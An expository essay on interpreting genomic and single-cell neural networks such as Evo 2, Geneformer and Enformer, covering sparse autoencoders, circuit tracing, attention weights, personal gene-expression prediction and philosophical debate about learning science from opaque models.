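The readings are perfect when only one feature is active. When A and B are both active, each reads at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. It also makes single units hard to interpret. For example, if the first unit's value is −0.5, either B or C could be active.

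The smaller version of Evo 2 passes 4,096 numbers per DNA letter from layer to layer. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the example, so a layer could hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Someone who records only the units' values doesn't know which directions the network uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find them. It turns a layer's activity $x$ into a long list of feature values $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

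$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, like A, B and C above. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

The step $\sigma$ keeps the list sparse by setting most feature values to zero. Without this restriction, the autoencoder could rebuild the two units in the example from any two directions that don't lie on the same line, and we would learn nothing about the network from them. If the autoencoder has three features and can use only one at a time, A, B and C are the directions that rebuild the first three rows of the table without error.

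Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying the insides of AI models, describes in *Interpreting Evo 2* the version of $\sigma$ it used with the Arc Institute, the research organisation behind Evo 2. The autoencoder processes 16,384 DNA letters at once and keeps only the largest feature values in the whole batch, up to an average of 64 active features per letter, so complicated stretches of DNA can use more and simple ones fewer. Brixi and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive for 10 million inputs during training, and they add a term to the training error that trains dead features to account for whatever the others miss.

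The autoencoder produces features without names. To label them, Brixi and colleagues compared stretches of DNA that contain something known, such as a gene for a particular type of RNA, with stretches that don't, and looked for features that were more active in the first group. They measured some of the matches with the F1 score, which combines two percentages. Suppose a sequence has 1,600 protein-coding letters, and a feature is active at 1,000 letters, 800 of them coding. Then 80% of its activity is in the right place (its precision), and it covers 50% of the coding letters (its recall). The score is

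$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$

A perfect match scores 1. Goodfire used a variant of this score from InterPLM, a 2024 project in which Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to networks trained on proteins.

### What researchers found in Evo 2

Goodfire trained autoencoders on several layers of Evo 2 and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, because its biological features looked the most interesting on first inspection. Brixi and colleagues report that the main autoencoder has 32,768 features, eight times the 4,096 numbers it reconstructs. They trained it on Evo 2's activity at one billion DNA letters, half from bacteria and archaea and half from eukaryotes. They matched some of the features to known biology, including those below.

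| Feature number | Where it is most active |
|---|---|
| 15680 | Protein-coding DNA, in both humans and bacteria |
| 28339 | Introns, the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA |
| 1050 | The first letters of an exon, a part that the cell keeps |
| 25666 | The last letter of an exon |
| 28741 | DNA for the parts of proteins that coil into a helix |
| 22326 | DNA for the parts of proteins that form flat sheets |
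| 19746 | Prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's |
| 24278 | DNA just after a mutation that garbles or cuts short a protein |

The last feature comes from a second autoencoder that the group trained only on eukaryotes. Other features respond to short patterns near human genes, and these patterns closely resemble known protein-binding sites.

A single feature in Evo 2 tracks the shape of a protein, which is remarkable because the model learned only to predict the next letter of DNA. Brixi and colleagues picked each of these features from a list of tens of thousands, and the best match in a list that long can look good by chance. Testing the chosen feature on new DNA guards against this. They did this for feature 24278, which they selected using one set of human sequences and then scored (F1) on another 500. They also plot F1 scores for the four features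 related to exons and introns, using 1,000 human genes. For the exon-start feature, they decided to count the first 25 letters of each exon as correct after seeing where the feature tended to be active, which would raise its score.

They also applied the exon and intron features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data, and the features marked out the gene's structure. This is only a modest test of generalisation, because the training data included the African elephant, a close relative, and the group used the elephant's genes to locate the mammoth's exons.

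A label can also be too narrow. In *E. coli*, the prophage feature is active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence. Brixi and colleagues scrambled the letters of every spacer in one array, which removed the viral DNA, but the feature's activity stayed the same. When they instead replaced every repeat with the same scrambled sequence, the feature was inactive for only the first two spacers, perhaps because Evo 2 reads from left to right and could detect the new repeat after seeing it a few times. When they gave each repeat a different scrambled sequence, the whole pattern of activity broke down.

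Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral DNA. Their results also show that "prophage" only partly describes the feature, since the feature's activation within a CRISPR array depends on the repeats and not on whether any viral DNA is present.

It is harder to say how much of the layer's activity all 32,768 features capture together. In describing the autoencoder, Brixi and colleagues explain how they minimised the rebuilding error but don't report how much error remained. Even a small error could matter if it comes from rare patterns that the features miss. A pattern that occurs once in a billion letters would appear about once in the autoencoder's training data, but about 2,400 times in the 2.4 trillion letters used to train Evo 2.

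The autoencoder also covers only one layer of the smaller Evo 2 network, at an intermediate stage of the network's training. The autoencoder has about 268 million parameters, well over half as many as AlphaGenome. Autoencoders of this size for all 32 layers would total 8.6 billion parameters, more than the network itself.

### Tracing effects through Geneformer

A list of features in one layer doesn't show how the network computes them or what it uses them for. Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen investigated this in Geneformer and scGPT, another network trained on single cells. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, he trained an autoencoder on every layer of both and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. He reports that standard methods, which look for a small number of perpendicular directions, miss 99.8% of these features, as expected if the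 networks use superposition. But the totals aren't counts of the features the networks really have. The Geneformer autoencoders had room for 4,608 features in each of 18 layers, or 82,944 in all, and he obtained nearly that many.

He labelled each Geneformer feature by finding the 50 genes most closely associated with it and checking whether databases list unusually many of them under one biological process. For example, if a process involves 1% of all genes, a random set of 50 would include an average of 0.5 genes from it, so finding ten would be strong evidence of a connection. Such a label describes a group of genes and doesn't always make sense as a description of the cell. One highly connected feature is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", although the experiment used K562, an ordinary laboratory line of leukaemia cells.

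To trace a feature's effects, Kendiukhov runs the network on a cell, removes the feature's contribution to its layer, and runs the later layers on the result. He then records how much each feature in those layers changes. He counts an effect if its average size is more than half the typical spread of the feature's values and it is consistent enough across cells.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced 120 Geneformer features, 30 in each of four layers, using 200 K562 cells. Kendiukhov chose features with good biological labels and found 52,116 effects. Some form chains that resemble known biology. For example, removing a DNA-damage feature in the first layer weakens another DNA-damage feature in layer 5 and a cell-division feature in the last layer. Removing the layer-5 feature also weakens the cell-division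 feature. The two processes are linked in cells, which stop dividing when their DNA is damaged.

Among the effects where both features have labels, 52.9% connect features with at least one label in common. Sharing one label is weak evidence that two features are related, because many features have a large number of labels. Some connected pairs share more than 100, so unrelated features could easily have one in common.

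Starting from labelled features might also miss important parts of the network. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore removed all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to study, one at a time, and measured the effects on layers 6, 11 and 17. This took 17.7 hours on a laptop. Without saving and reusing the results of the unaltered runs, it would have taken about 20 days.

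He found 1,393,850 effects, about 2.5% of the 56 million possible pairs of a removed feature and a later one. The average feature had 343 effects and the most connected one had 2,138. Layer 6 received almost half of the effects and layer 17 less than a fifth, so a single feature's influence fades in more distant layers.

Kendiukhov describes the exhaustive study's total as 27 times the 52,116 effects in the earlier study, which he now attributes to 30 features. The comparison is unreliable because the earlier study attributes those effects to 120 features in four layers, and its separate counts for the four layers add up to 164,872. For layer 5 alone, the earlier study lists 41,684 effects from 30 features, or 1,389 per feature across 12 later layers. That is about 116 per feature in each later layer, compared with 114 in the exhaustive study. The 30 labelled features were therefore about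 as well connected as the rest of the layer, and the new total is larger mainly because it covers 135 times as many features.

The exhaustive study used only 20 K562 cells per feature, which Kendiukhov acknowledges makes small effects hard to detect. The earlier study used 200 cells and found a similar number of effects per layer, so the total probably isn't far off, although individual effects near the cut-off may be wrong. The exhaustive study is also a single-author preprint about one layer of 18, with effects measured in three later layers and one type of cell. Kendiukhov suggests testing other networks in the same way, including scGPT and protein networks.

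### Are the most important features the ones without labels?

Of the 20 most connected features in layer 5, 12 (60%) have a biological label, slightly more than the 53.8% of all features in the layer, so whether a feature has a label seems unrelated to how connected it is. Kendiukhov instead contrasts the eight unlabelled features with the 53.8%, and takes them as evidence that earlier work was biased towards familiar biology.

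Someone who studies only labelled features will miss eight of the 20 most connected features and nearly half of all features in the layer. The unlabelled features might represent biology that the databases don't cover, combinations of processes that no single label fits, or something the network uses in its own calculations. The tracing can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Kendiukhov also suggests that a few highly connected features act as bottlenecks. Of the features he traced, 72 (1.8%) have more than 1,000 effects each. The counts he lists for the top 20 imply that these 72 account for between 6% and 7% of all effects. They are more connected than average, but over 90% of the effects come from other features.

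### Removing several features at once

Effects of single removals can be misleading, as the "or" network showed earlier, so Kendiukhov also removed features in twos and threes. He chose eight sets of three features, mostly with related labels, and tested every combination in 200 cells. For three features he calculated

$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$

where $d_A$ is the effect of removing A alone and $d_{ABC}$ the effect of removing all three. If the features act independently and their effects simply add up, $R$ is 1. The average was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for sets of three with related labels. Of 5,000 measurements on later features, only seven showed a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate ones. Kendiukhov concludes that the network is highly redundant and that the redundancy grows as more features are removed.

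This use of "redundant" conflicts with the ordinary one. Two parts are usually called redundant if each can do the job without the other, like the proteins in the "or" network. Removing both then does more damage than the two separate removals added together. The table applies Kendiukhov's ratio to three simple cases in which A and B are both active and a later feature has the value 1.

| The later feature is active if | Fall when A is removed | Fall when B is removed | Fall when both are removed | Ratio |
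|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is active | 0 | 0 | 1 | Above any limit (1 ÷ 0) |
| Each adds ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are both active | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

True backups would produce a ratio above 1, so the experiments suggest that the tested features rarely back each other up. Kendiukhov also concludes that the network doesn't contain units of logic that need several of these features at once. This doesn't follow, because we would also expect a ratio below 1 if the later feature needed both A and B.

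The ratios may also be low because the features form a chain. Each set had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. If A activates B and B activates C, removing A already switches off the other two, so removing them as well makes no difference. The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 would then be unsurprising, because the ratio in a perfect chain would be 1/2 for two features and 1/3 for three.

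The earlier study fits this reading better. In about 80% of the effects it reported, removing a feature made a later feature less active. Kendiukhov calls these effects inhibitory, although they mean that the removed feature had been supporting the later one. He took them as a sign that features mostly carry information the network needs.

Testing all combinations of features would take much longer than testing single features. A laptop took about 16 seconds to test each feature, and layer 5 has 8.3 million pairs of traced features and 11 billion sets of three. At the same speed, testing the pairs would take about four years, and testing the sets of three would take about 5,600 years.

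### Is a list of 1.4 million effects an explanation?

Reading the list nonstop at one effect per second would take 16 days. Kendiukhov estimates that a list for the whole network would contain tens of millions of effects. If every pair of layers had as many effects as the three pairs he measured, there would be about 71 million. Recording an effect's two features and its size takes around 50 bits, so the full list would fill about 440 megabytes, compared with 632 megabytes for the network's parameters.

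A full explanation has to give the network's output for every input, and the list can't do this for any input. It records the average change in one type of cell when a feature is removed. It doesn't contain the rule for calculating a later feature's value from the earlier ones, or the steps from the last layer's features to the predicted genes. Two networks could also have the same list and behave differently, because the effects of removing single features in one type of cell don't determine what happens in other cells or when several features change together. The list's length is a lesser problem, because a computer could search it.

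Nanda and colleagues could replace most of the modular-addition network's middle layer with formulas without losing accuracy, but Kendiukhov's list doesn't provide anything that could replace a part of Geneformer. It shows which features are connected but not what each one does with its inputs. The list could still save a lot of work. Someone who wants to know how Geneformer represents DNA damage, for example, could start with a few hundred connected features and ignore tens of thousands of others.

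### Different features for the same network

The wiring diagram also depends on which features the autoencoder finds, and these can differ between autoencoders. Suppose a network represents protein-coding DNA with the direction (1, 0.2) if the gene is on one strand and (1, −0.2) if it is on the other. An autoencoder with room for only one feature would do best with (1, 0), a general "coding" feature that leaves a squared error of 0.04 per example. With room for two features, it would find one for each strand and leave no error. The general feature would have split in two even though the network was the same. In Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues found both features for genes in general and features for genes on one strand.

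Features can also merge. In the earlier example with two units, A and B together produce the activity (0.5, 0.87). If they often occur together and the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time, it can reduce its error by adding a fourth feature for "A and B". That feature results from the one-feature limit, since the network itself stores A and B separately.

Some tracing results also depend on the autoencoders' training data. Kendiukhov found this by tracing the same Geneformer network on the same 200 K562 cells with two sets of autoencoders. He had trained one set only on K562 cells and the other on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from many human tissues.

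| | Autoencoders trained on K562 cells | Autoencoders trained on many tissues |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that connect features with a label in common | 52.9% | 68.8% |
| Label of the most connected feature | Golgi organisation | Histone modification |
| Effects where removal lowers the later feature | 80.1% | 79.9% |

The comparison between the first two rows is imperfectly controlled, since he traced a different selection of labelled features each time and had many-tissue autoencoders for only four layers. But when he kept those autoencoders and switched to cells from other tissues, the share of effects with a common label barely changed, at 68.5%. This suggests that the share depends more on the autoencoder than on the cells. The last row suggests that some overall statistics are more stable than the individual features.

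These differences make it difficult to say what fraction of a network researchers have identified. An autoencoder with twice as many hidden units might find twice as many features, which would change the fraction with labels even though nobody had learned anything new about the network. Reconstruction error is a better measure because it doesn't depend on counting features. An even better measure would be how much worse the network's predictions become when the reconstructed activity replaces the original.

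Circuits have a similar problem, as Hadad and colleagues' six-component example showed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. Finding a circuit is also formally hard, but even unlimited computing power wouldn't help to choose between circuits that all pass the same tests.

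One reply is that different explanations can all be true. A map of countries and a map of provinces divide the same land differently, and neither is wrong. This reply fits split features, because the general feature and the two narrower ones describe the same activity in more or less detail. It is weaker when two explanations imply different results from changing a particular part of the network. A researcher can then make the change and see which explanation is right. Such tests can rule out some explanations, but several may remain.

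### Partial findings that are useful

Some researchers don't aim for a full explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control what a network does. Goodfire also has practical goals for Evo 2. It hopes to extract biological knowledge that nobody has yet found in the network, and to steer the network towards DNA with chosen properties by turning features up or down. Goodfire reports early signs of success with steering, but says it is considerably harder than with a language model.

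In his exhaustive study, Kendiukhov tried steering Geneformer with 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. He multiplied each feature's activity by five in immature cells and checked whether the network's predictions became more like those for mature cells. Amplifying any of the three features from the last layer made the predictions more similar in every cell, but amplifying the four from layer 11 made them less similar in most cells. A feature's usual activity is therefore a poor guide to how changing it will affect the network's predictions. All the shifts were tiny, averaging 0.001 to 0.003 for most features on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

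Features are more promising as a way to find things in DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets anyone browse Evo 2's features across about 100 bacterial genomes, and the institute says that many have very high F1 scores on those genomes. The researchers selected these features because they match something known, so the scores are little evidence about the others.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost only in the prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The researchers smoothed the feature's activity, discarded weak signals and scored the result on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

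| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2's prophage feature | 0.636 |
| A small classifier trained on Evo 2's activity | 0.680 |
| geNomad, a specialised program | about 0.79 |

This is a good result for a feature from a network trained without virus labels, and it is close to that of a classifier trained specifically to recognise viral DNA. But Brixi and colleagues found the feature by looking for activity in regions that geNomad had already marked as viral. A biologist who wants to find prophages would do better to use geNomad directly. Features would be most valuable for patterns that no existing program can find, but those patterns are also the hardest to check, because there is no list of correct answers to compare them with.

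## Does explaining the network explain the biology?

A complete and correct account of a network could still give a wrong picture of cells, because the network may model them incorrectly. Such an account explains how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. Explaining the biology requires working out what causes what in an organism, which takes evidence from organisms, such as what happens when a researcher switches off a gene.

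A full explanation of a network can fail to explain the biology, even when the network predicts perfectly. Suppose a gene R switches on two other genes, A and B, and nothing else affects them. A and B are then always on or off together, which biologists call co-expression. A network that learns to fill in hidden genes can predict B without error by copying A. But if a researcher switches off A in a cell where R is active, B stays on, and the network wrongly predicts that it is off. The rule "B is the same as A" fully explains this network, even though A doesn't regulate B.

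### Do attention weights show which genes regulate which?

In transformers such as Geneformer and scGPT, numbers called attention weights set how much each other gene in the cell contributes when a layer updates its representation of one gene. Both networks' designers suggested that these weights could reveal which genes regulate which, and later researchers have used them this way.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared attention weights with experiments in which researchers turned down one gene at a time and measured how the others responded. For each experiment, he ranked the other genes by their attention weight with the turned-down gene and checked whether the genes that changed came near the top. His measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks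 above a randomly chosen gene that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What ranks the genes | K562 leukaemia cells | RPE1 retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention weights | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the turned-down gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene varies between cells | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties of each gene, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

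The three properties are a gene's average expression, its variance, and the share of cells in which the measurement misses it. None of them depends on which gene the researchers turned down, so they rank genes the same way in every experiment. They still do well because some genes change after almost any disturbance. A score that favours those genes will seem to contain information about regulation, even if it contains none about particular pairs of genes.

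Kendiukhov checked this by comparing only genes with similar values for all three properties. Attention then scored 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells. There is strong evidence that attention adds nothing to these simple properties for this prediction. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that attention captures co-expression. Attention and correlation scored the same in one K562 dataset, but attention did better in RPE1 cells and worse in experiments that increased the activity of K562 genes instead of reducing it.

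He also tried ablation, which means switching off parts of the network. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, 18 in each of its 18 layers, and he ranked them by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets. Switching off the 50 best-matching heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads instead lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the heads that look regulatory make no causal contribution.

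There may be a simpler reason. The intact network's score of 0.704 comes from the attention weights in layer 13. If the scores after ablation come from the same layer, switching off parts of later layers cannot affect them, because information flows forward through the network. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. The match with TRRUST is strongest in late layers, so many of the 50 heads may also be in layers too late to affect the score, whereas the random heads come from all layers.

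The comparison with simple gene properties doesn't depend on the ablation, but Kendiukhov acknowledges that nobody has shown that this method can recover known regulation, so a negative result could be due to a flaw in the method. He also gives conflicting figures for how much of attention's match with TRRUST remains after correcting for gene properties. In one analysis it loses about 76%, but elsewhere he writes that it keeps 97%.

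### Feature labels and regulation

Features might contain information about regulation that attention weights don't. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for it in his atlas of 107,052 features from Geneformer and scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of the features in each layer have a biological label.

The feature labels describe something that Geneformer uses. When 50 labelled features were removed one at a time, the median effect on predictions for genes under the feature's label was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which shows no such preference, but every gene's expression had to be set to 1 in that test because the original values hadn't been kept. Even for Geneformer, a label such as "DNA repair" only groups certain genes together, and a network could learn that grouping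 from co-expression.

He tested for regulation with 48 transcription factors, the proteins that regulate genes by attaching to DNA. For each factor, he ran Geneformer on 20 cells in which researchers had turned that factor down, found the features whose activity changed, and checked whether their genes matched the factor's known targets in TRRUST. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes he tested, which were these 48 factors and 52 other genes. But the features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 factors, or 6.2%, and his goal for the study was at least 30%.

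The 6.2% is the share of transcription factors that matched, three out of 48. It doesn't measure how many features are regulatory or how many of the network's predictions are right. If each factor had a 5% chance of a false match, 48 factors would produce 2.4 matches on average, so three matches could easily be luck. When he repeated the test with autoencoders trained on many tissues, five factors matched, none of them from the original three.

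Kendiukhov takes the second test as proof that the limit lies in Geneformer rather than the autoencoders, but that test changed only the cells used to train the autoencoders. Both tests used few cells per transcription factor and the same database, TRRUST, which contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships. A factor can also have different targets in different cell types, so some of the targets listed in TRRUST may be inactive in K562 cells.

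The network also received cells in which the other genes had already responded, so it never had to predict the response. A more direct test would lower a factor in the data for an undisturbed cell, record which other genes the network then predicts will change, and compare them with the genes that changed in the experiment. The low match rate is expected if Geneformer learned no regulation, but it would also be unsurprising if Geneformer had learned some. Both studies are preprints by the same author, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

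### Predicting differences between people

Natural differences between people's genomes allow a different test of networks that predict gene expression from DNA. If a network has learned how DNA controls expression, it should be able to predict from two people's DNA which of them makes more RNA from a given gene. Predicting which genes are generally more active is easier, and a network can do it perfectly while getting every difference between people wrong.

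| Gene | Person 1, measured | Person 2, measured | Person 1, predicted | Person 2, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Within each person, the predictions are exactly proportional to the measurements, so the correlation across genes is 1. But for every gene, the network predicts more RNA for the person who has less.

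Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, found something similar in real data. They tested Enformer, then the leading network of its kind, using the genomes of 839 people and RNA measurements from each person's cerebral cortex. Enformer reads 196,608 letters of DNA and learned from the reference genome, the standard sequence biologists use for comparison. Across 13,397 genes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression. When predictions for each gene were compared across people, the correlation averaged 0.01 over the 6,825 genes tested. Enformer's predictions were significantly related to the measurements for 598 genes, but for 195 of these it tended to predict higher expression for people who had lower expression.

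Nearby DNA does contain usable information about these differences. PrediXcan, an older method, uses data from many people to estimate the effect of each common variant near a gene, then adds up the effects. On 1,570 genes that both methods could handle, PrediXcan's average correlation was 0.26 and Enformer's was 0.02. None of PrediXcan's significant predictions went in the wrong direction. But it can't predict the effect of a variant absent from its training data.

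Enformer did very well on a few genes, including *DDX11*, for which the correlation across people was 0.85. Sasse and colleagues used in-silico mutagenesis to show that this prediction depended on one variant, which a separate statistical analysis of human populations had also identified as the cause. For *GSTM3*, however, the correlation was −0.49. The prediction depended mainly on two common variants, and population data suggested that Enformer had the direction of both effects wrong.

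The same pattern held across the 256 genes examined closely. Five or fewer variants drove the predictions for 85% of them, and where Enformer predicted the wrong direction, the main variants behind its prediction nearly always had effects opposite to those in the population data. Population data can mix up the effects of neighbouring variants, but a reversed sign is still a strong hint of an error. Attribution therefore explained the network and revealed that it was wrong, so a full explanation of Enformer would include its mistake about *GSTM3*.

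Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, reached the same conclusion using data from 421 other people. They tested Enformer and three other networks. Even for genes where the networks picked up some effect of the variants, they often got its direction wrong. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, a review, explains why the networks could still predict well across genes. General rules, such as what a binding site looks like, are much the same from gene to gene, so a network can learn them from a single genome.

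Newer results are mixed. *GenVarFormer* (2025) compares methods of predicting gene expression in cancer samples, which differ in their mutations. Borzoi, another network trained on reference DNA, had an average correlation of 0.0043 across samples. Using a gene's average expression in the same cancer subtype as the prediction gave 0.0749. GenVarFormer, a network trained on mutations, reached 0.2187, including on genes and samples absent from its training data. This is a large improvement, but the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

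Other groups are also training networks on personal genomes. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) trained a network called Variformer this way in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* argues for using large groups of people with both DNA and RNA data. However, Nagai and colleagues found in their review that earlier gains from such training transferred poorly to new genes and populations.

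High scores across genes may also be less impressive than they look. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* that these scores come largely from predicting whether a gene is on or off. Suppose half of all genes are off, with an expression of 0, and the other half average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A network that predicts 0 for every inactive gene and 5 for every active one has a correlation of 0.96, even though it predicts no differences among active genes. In their September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues call personal prediction "far from solved in a disease context".

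It is less clear how well AlphaGenome does on this test. Its strong results on variant benchmarks are encouraging, but Enformer had also beaten its competitors at predicting variant effects across the genome before Sasse and colleagues tested it on individual people.

### Why the data leave the answer open

AlphaGenome also learned from reference DNA. In a conference keynote presenting the work of Avsec and colleagues, Adam Kosiorek describes its training data as "just two i.i.d. examples" (independent and identically distributed, or roughly, separate samples from the same source). The two examples are the human and mouse reference genomes.

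The human genome has about three billion letters, enough for some 3,000 separate stretches as long as AlphaGenome's input, and the network can learn from all of them what a binding site looks like. But each stretch has a million input variables, and the human reference genome has only one letter at each position. The network is therefore never trained on a measurement of what happens when that letter changes. AlphaGenome's final round of training did include mutated DNA, but the target outputs were predictions from the teacher networks, not laboratory measurements.

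Adding people's genomes helps, but there are usually far more variants than people. Suppose a study measures a gene's expression in two people, and three variants lie near that gene. Expression is two units above normal in the person with variants 1 and 2, and exactly normal in the person with variants 2 and 3. Many sets of effects for the three variants fit these measurements perfectly.

| Effects of variants 1, 2 and 3 | Person with 1 and 2 | Person with 2 and 3 | Prediction for someone with only 2 |
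|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With 839 people and, say, 2,000 variants near a gene, there would be 1,161 more unknown effects than measurements. A method can still produce a single answer by favoring small effects, or effects from only a few variants, as PrediXcan does. That preference may be sensible, but the data don't show that the resulting answer is true. The problem is worse for a deep network, because it can also combine variants in ways that a simple sum can't. Variants that people inherit together leave even less independent information.

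Sasse and colleagues also trained a small network that takes only 40,001 letters as input and has a single layer of filters. It was about as accurate as Enformer, with a correlation across genes of 0.57 compared with Enformer's 0.58, and it had the same trouble with the direction of differences between people. Enformer can use an enhancer 50,000 letters away, which is outside the small network's input. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether Enformer relies on distant enhancers, let alone whether it uses them as a cell does.

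Single-cell data have the opposite proportions. Geneformer learned from about 5,000 times as many cells as there are genes in its dictionary. But cells from one person share the same DNA and often the same laboratory conditions, so they aren't fully independent samples. More cells also wouldn't settle every question. Undisturbed cells look exactly the same whether R switches on A and B separately or R switches on A, which then switches on B. Even a trillion such cells couldn't show which is true, but one experiment that switches off A could. Kendiukhov therefore recommends training networks on such experiments.

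### Is the missing evidence about the network or about the world?

Philosophers disagree about how much a network's opacity limits what scientists can learn from it. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main limit is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. In her view, scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing in detail how the model works.

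One of her examples is a fully transparent model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. The board ended up segregated. The rule is simple enough to carry out by hand, but it shows only how segregation *could* arise. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people do move for this reason, some of which came only years later.

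Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma from photographs of skin, and doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it so routinely that having had a test reveals little. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease. Because the networks are similarly opaque, Sullivan attributes the difference in what scientists can learn from them to the evidence linking what each network relies on to disease.

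The comparison shows that evidence matters, but it leaves open whether opacity matters too. Scientists might learn more from both networks if someone knew how they worked. Sullivan answers with the analogy of a climate scientist who uses a program to calculate factorials and doesn't need to know how the computer does the multiplication. But factorials have a short rule that everyone knows. Nobody has a similar rule for what a melanoma network computes, so a scientist can't treat its inner workings as a mere detail of how the computer carries out a familiar task.

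In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart develops an objection that he and a co-author had already raised. They distinguish knowing *that* things are connected from understanding *why* something happens. Deep networks can easily help with the first, for example by revealing a correlation. Beisbart and his co-author argue that understanding why requires knowing how the network arrives at its predictions, because a network can predict well from accidental correlations. Checking for this means examining the network, so understanding a network and reducing link uncertainty are not separate tasks.

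According to Beisbart, a scientist who wants to understand why a predicted event happens needs an explanation, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism, that is at least roughly correct. The scientist also has to accept it with good reason and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would happen if the circumstances were slightly different. A network that predicts accurately might contain such an explanation, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network usually can't tell whether it does, and so can't accept or use the explanation.

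His comparison with weather forecasting shows that deep networks are hard to explain for reasons beyond the amount of calculation. Nobody can follow every step of a conventional weather simulation, but its programmers know it contains an explanation because they built it on the laws of fluid motion. A deep network can forecast the weather nearly as well, or better, without anyone putting those laws into it. Scientists lack a description of how the network works that refers to air and heat instead of units and weights.

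A researcher can learn more by running a network many times and changing one input at a time, as in-silico mutagenesis does. Beisbart accepts that this can identify causes, but only if the network's predictions for the altered inputs are correct and changing one variable doesn't also change other causes missing from the data. Enformer's predictions for altered inputs are often wrong.

The genomic results support part of each position. The *GSTM3* result supports Sullivan, because population data were needed to expose Enformer's error, and even perfect knowledge of the network would not have corrected it. The *DDX11* result is better evidence for Beisbart. The correlation of 0.85 showed only that the prediction was good. Researchers learned which variant was responsible by examining what the network depended on and comparing it with independent evidence. They did this without coming close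 to a full explanation of Enformer, so understanding one biological effect may require knowing only a little of how the network works.

### Using a network to find things that can be checked

Opacity matters much less if scientists use a network only to decide what to investigate. Beisbart considers the usefulness of deep networks for discovery uncontroversial, unlike their use for justifying conclusions. In 2021, for example, mathematicians looking for a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed.

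They then used gradients to see which inputs mattered most, and three stood out. They guessed a formula from these three, found knots that didn't fit it, and revised it into a theorem they could prove. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network had reached its predictions in some absurd way.

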